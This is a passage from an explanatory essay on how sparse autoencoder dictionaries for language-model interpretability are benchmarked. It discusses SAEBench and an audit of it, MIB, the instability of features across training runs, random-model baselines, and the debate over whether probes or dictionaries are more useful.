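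Scores on the usual measures often did not match scores on the practical ones. At typical sparsities on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK ones but came first on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had clearer descriptions, but most designs became worse at isolating a concept in a few features as they grew. Only Matryoshka dictionaries generally became better at removing spurious correlations as they grew. Their advantage on that measure disappeared on the much smaller Pythia model, possibly because the model represents concepts such as professions too weakly to test. No sparsity was best for everything, though 50 to 150 active features was a reasonable compromise.

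Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited six of its measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. In one check, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the test's random seed. When the test deleted 50 features, the targeted probe perturbation scores averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the average score itself, for one run of each to distinguish them reliably.

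When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for the artificial data from its true features. Even at the recommended setting of ten deleted features, this dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2. Matryoshka came first on five measures, including the two that failed the audit. The other three are RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, and the audit did not cover absorption.

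Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came out best with each seed. If a developer trains each variant once and reports the best, its lead may well be due to chance.

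The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five. The datasets came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which was mostly critical of dictionaries. This reuse fits the working criterion for accumulation well, because assembling the labelled datasets again would have taken a lot of work.

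### Dictionaries against ordinary activations

SAEBench mostly compares dictionaries with one another. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares them with other methods. It has two tracks, covering four main tasks and five models.

One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. It replaces the activations outside a proposed circuit with activations from a different input, then measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. It repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method can't do well just by proposing a large circuit.

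For most models the correct circuit is unknown, so the team also trained one model to contain a known circuit. The best of ten methods and variants scored 0.81 at picking out its connections, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A slow method that measures the effect of each connection exactly scored 0.28. The team ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the low score. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several connections act together.

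The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, adding 17 + 25 digit by digit requires carrying a one, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, while adding 30 + 47 requires no carrying. If a method has correctly found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activation from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

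For this test, Mueller and colleagues used released dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They trained a filter to select the features that best matched each concept, and gave the same help to a method that simply selects entries of the original activation. Distributed alignment search, a third method, learns new directions specifically for the concept. Some of the average scores across layers were:

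| Concept | Model | Learned directions | Activation entries | Dictionary features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
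| Carried digit | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Dictionary features did worse than the raw entries they were supposed to improve on. The scores for the carried digit may instead be low because the models don't carry digits. This kind of test can find a concept only if the researchers have correctly guessed how the model solves the problem.

Other groups have since improved on these results in a competition built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well, and that non-linear methods did much better at locating concepts. Such comparisons are easier when everyone uses the same tasks and the same private test set.

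### Retraining from another random seed

If a dictionary finds the model's true features, a second training run should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one part of Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

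Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

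When spike sorters disagree, the units that only one sorter finds are mostly not well-isolated neurons. Dictionary features that appear in only one training run are harder to dismiss, because although their descriptions were less accurate on average, some of the features were very clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A single training run therefore misses features that a user might want.

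Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and an older design, which they also found to be more stable. They learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary had started from the same seed. Similarities between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

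Retraining may also change less than these percentages suggest. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best one-to-one pairing gives a similarity of 0.6 for both pairs, so neither feature counts as shared, yet both dictionaries span the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, where individual unstable features changed from run to run but groups of them occupied much the same region of activation space.

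They also found that the stable features contribute most to reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones tend to be rare and respond to superficial details of the text. Pooling the distinct features from several runs produced a more stable dictionary that explained as much of the variance. A release could include a stability estimate for each feature, so that users would know which ones were likely to reappear after retraining, though its makers would have to do the extra runs.

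Some uses of a dictionary don't depend on whether another training run would have divided the activations the same way. For example, the Qwen Team stopped a model from mixing Chinese into English answers by suppressing one feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activations. A claim such as "this model has no feature for deception" would need much stronger evidence, because the feature might only be missing from that dictionary.

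### Larger dictionaries and split features

Training a larger dictionary does not show which features are the right ones. Leask and colleagues studied eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the feature overlapped with existing ones, so the same information was added twice.

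The large dictionaries contained both kinds of extra feature, so small dictionaries are incomplete, and some of the extra features in large ones repeat old information in a different form. Some of these repeats were narrower versions of a broad feature, while others each resembled several old features, like the blue square in the earlier example.

The team trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first to take these combinations apart. A feature for Einstein split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is hard to say whether the model has a feature for Einstein or only for the parts, and training a larger dictionary would not resolve this.

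Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and keep the one that works best for their task. This supports Google DeepMind's decision to release dictionaries of many sizes for the same layer. Papers about "the" feature for a concept should name the dictionary, since one of a different size may have three such features or none. Matryoshka training is meant to keep the broad features alongside the narrow ones, but researchers still have to choose the sizes of the nested groups.

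### Random models and random features

A clear description can make a feature seem like a discovery about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size, then trained dictionaries on the activations. They had a language model describe 100 features from each dictionary and checked how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

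In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell to chance in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared. A random network evidently preserves enough of the text for a dictionary to pick out particular words.

Most features in random models, though, responded to only one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So the descriptions of a trained model's features may be accurate, but that isn't evidence that the model learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

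Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In their main baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The results were close to those of fully trained dictionaries:

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
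| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to nearly any direction that training favours.

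Baselines with stricter limits did worse. When the directions were fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. In one comparison, the sparse probing score still matched the trained dictionary's at 0.70. But probing uses only the feature strengths, and the encoder that calculates them was trained. With a fixed random encoder, the probing score was 0.65.

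Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Their baselines take little enough compute that developers can run them alongside a new design. A dictionary that clearly beats them has at least learned something that the random versions could not.

### Steering and simple probes

Other studies test whether dictionaries are the best tool for a particular job, such as steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that strengthening a dictionary feature worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. It also worked less well than adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

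Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to dictionaries. When they used supervision to choose and label the features, dictionaries performed nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. This suggests that the dictionaries' earlier poor scores came partly from unsuitable features or misleading descriptions. But supervision gives up some of a dictionary's main attraction, which is finding features that nobody specified in advance.

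Detecting a known concept is another common task. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. A probe for Gemma 2 2B needs 2,304 weights and a constant, far fewer parameters than any dictionary has.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. The dictionaries did worse. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

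Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionaries in conditions where they might have an advantage, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. On average across their datasets, ordinary probes did better in each condition. They also noted that earlier reports of success had each studied one example, such as removing bias from a classifier, and that the quality of the comparisons varied.

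Nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, whereas a dictionary offers a list of candidates to look through. Most benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they need labelled concepts to calculate a score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests examine only a small part of a dictionary. But dictionaries used for discovery should also be compared with simpler methods. When Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries to look for misleading patterns and poor labels in datasets, simpler methods found similar problems.

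### What the field should share next

These results have contributed to a disagreement about what interpretability research is for. Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, leads the Google DeepMind team that Smith and colleagues belong to. In December 2025 he and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems.

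Google DeepMind advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Projects driven by curiosity still have a place, but it recommends giving them a time limit and using a proxy task to check whether the findings are useful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

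Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao thinks the field has made plenty of progress towards simple circuits that faithfully describe what a model does, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further and argues that people almost never make the most important breakthroughs with a plan for using them. Before they had their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world.

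Past findings give some reason to be patient with basic research. Stanford University's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which basic findings later improved AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for a different kind of language model. However, a list of successes can't show how often basic research brings no improvement, and these examples did not depend on released dictionaries.

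The dispute continued in 2026 with *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which objects that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's insides, yet have to beat them on the same tasks. The essay argues that work then survives if it raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Its example is software that describes activations in words, which can describe thoughts the model never had.

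Much of the technical work of 2026 nevertheless accepts the pragmatic standard. Jørgensen and Hansen defended dictionaries by raising their score on AxBench. Chanin's audit is a problem for both sides, because measurable tasks help little if the scores are mostly noise, and claims of understanding also need some kind of test. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the team behind the probing study, takes a middle position. It calls for evidence of improvement on useful tasks, but considers it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of sparse autoencoders.

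The two positions favour different shared resources. A researcher with labelled examples can easily train a probe, so there is little reason to release a large collection of probes. Labelled data is scarce, and so are tests that distinguish good methods from bad ones. On the pragmatic view, someone with a fixed budget should probably fund these before another set of dictionaries.

A dictionary may be useful in ways its makers did not foresee, as the Allen Institute's hippocampal recordings were. But language models go out of date quickly, so a dictionary's long-term value depends on whether researchers use it to find mechanisms that newer models share.
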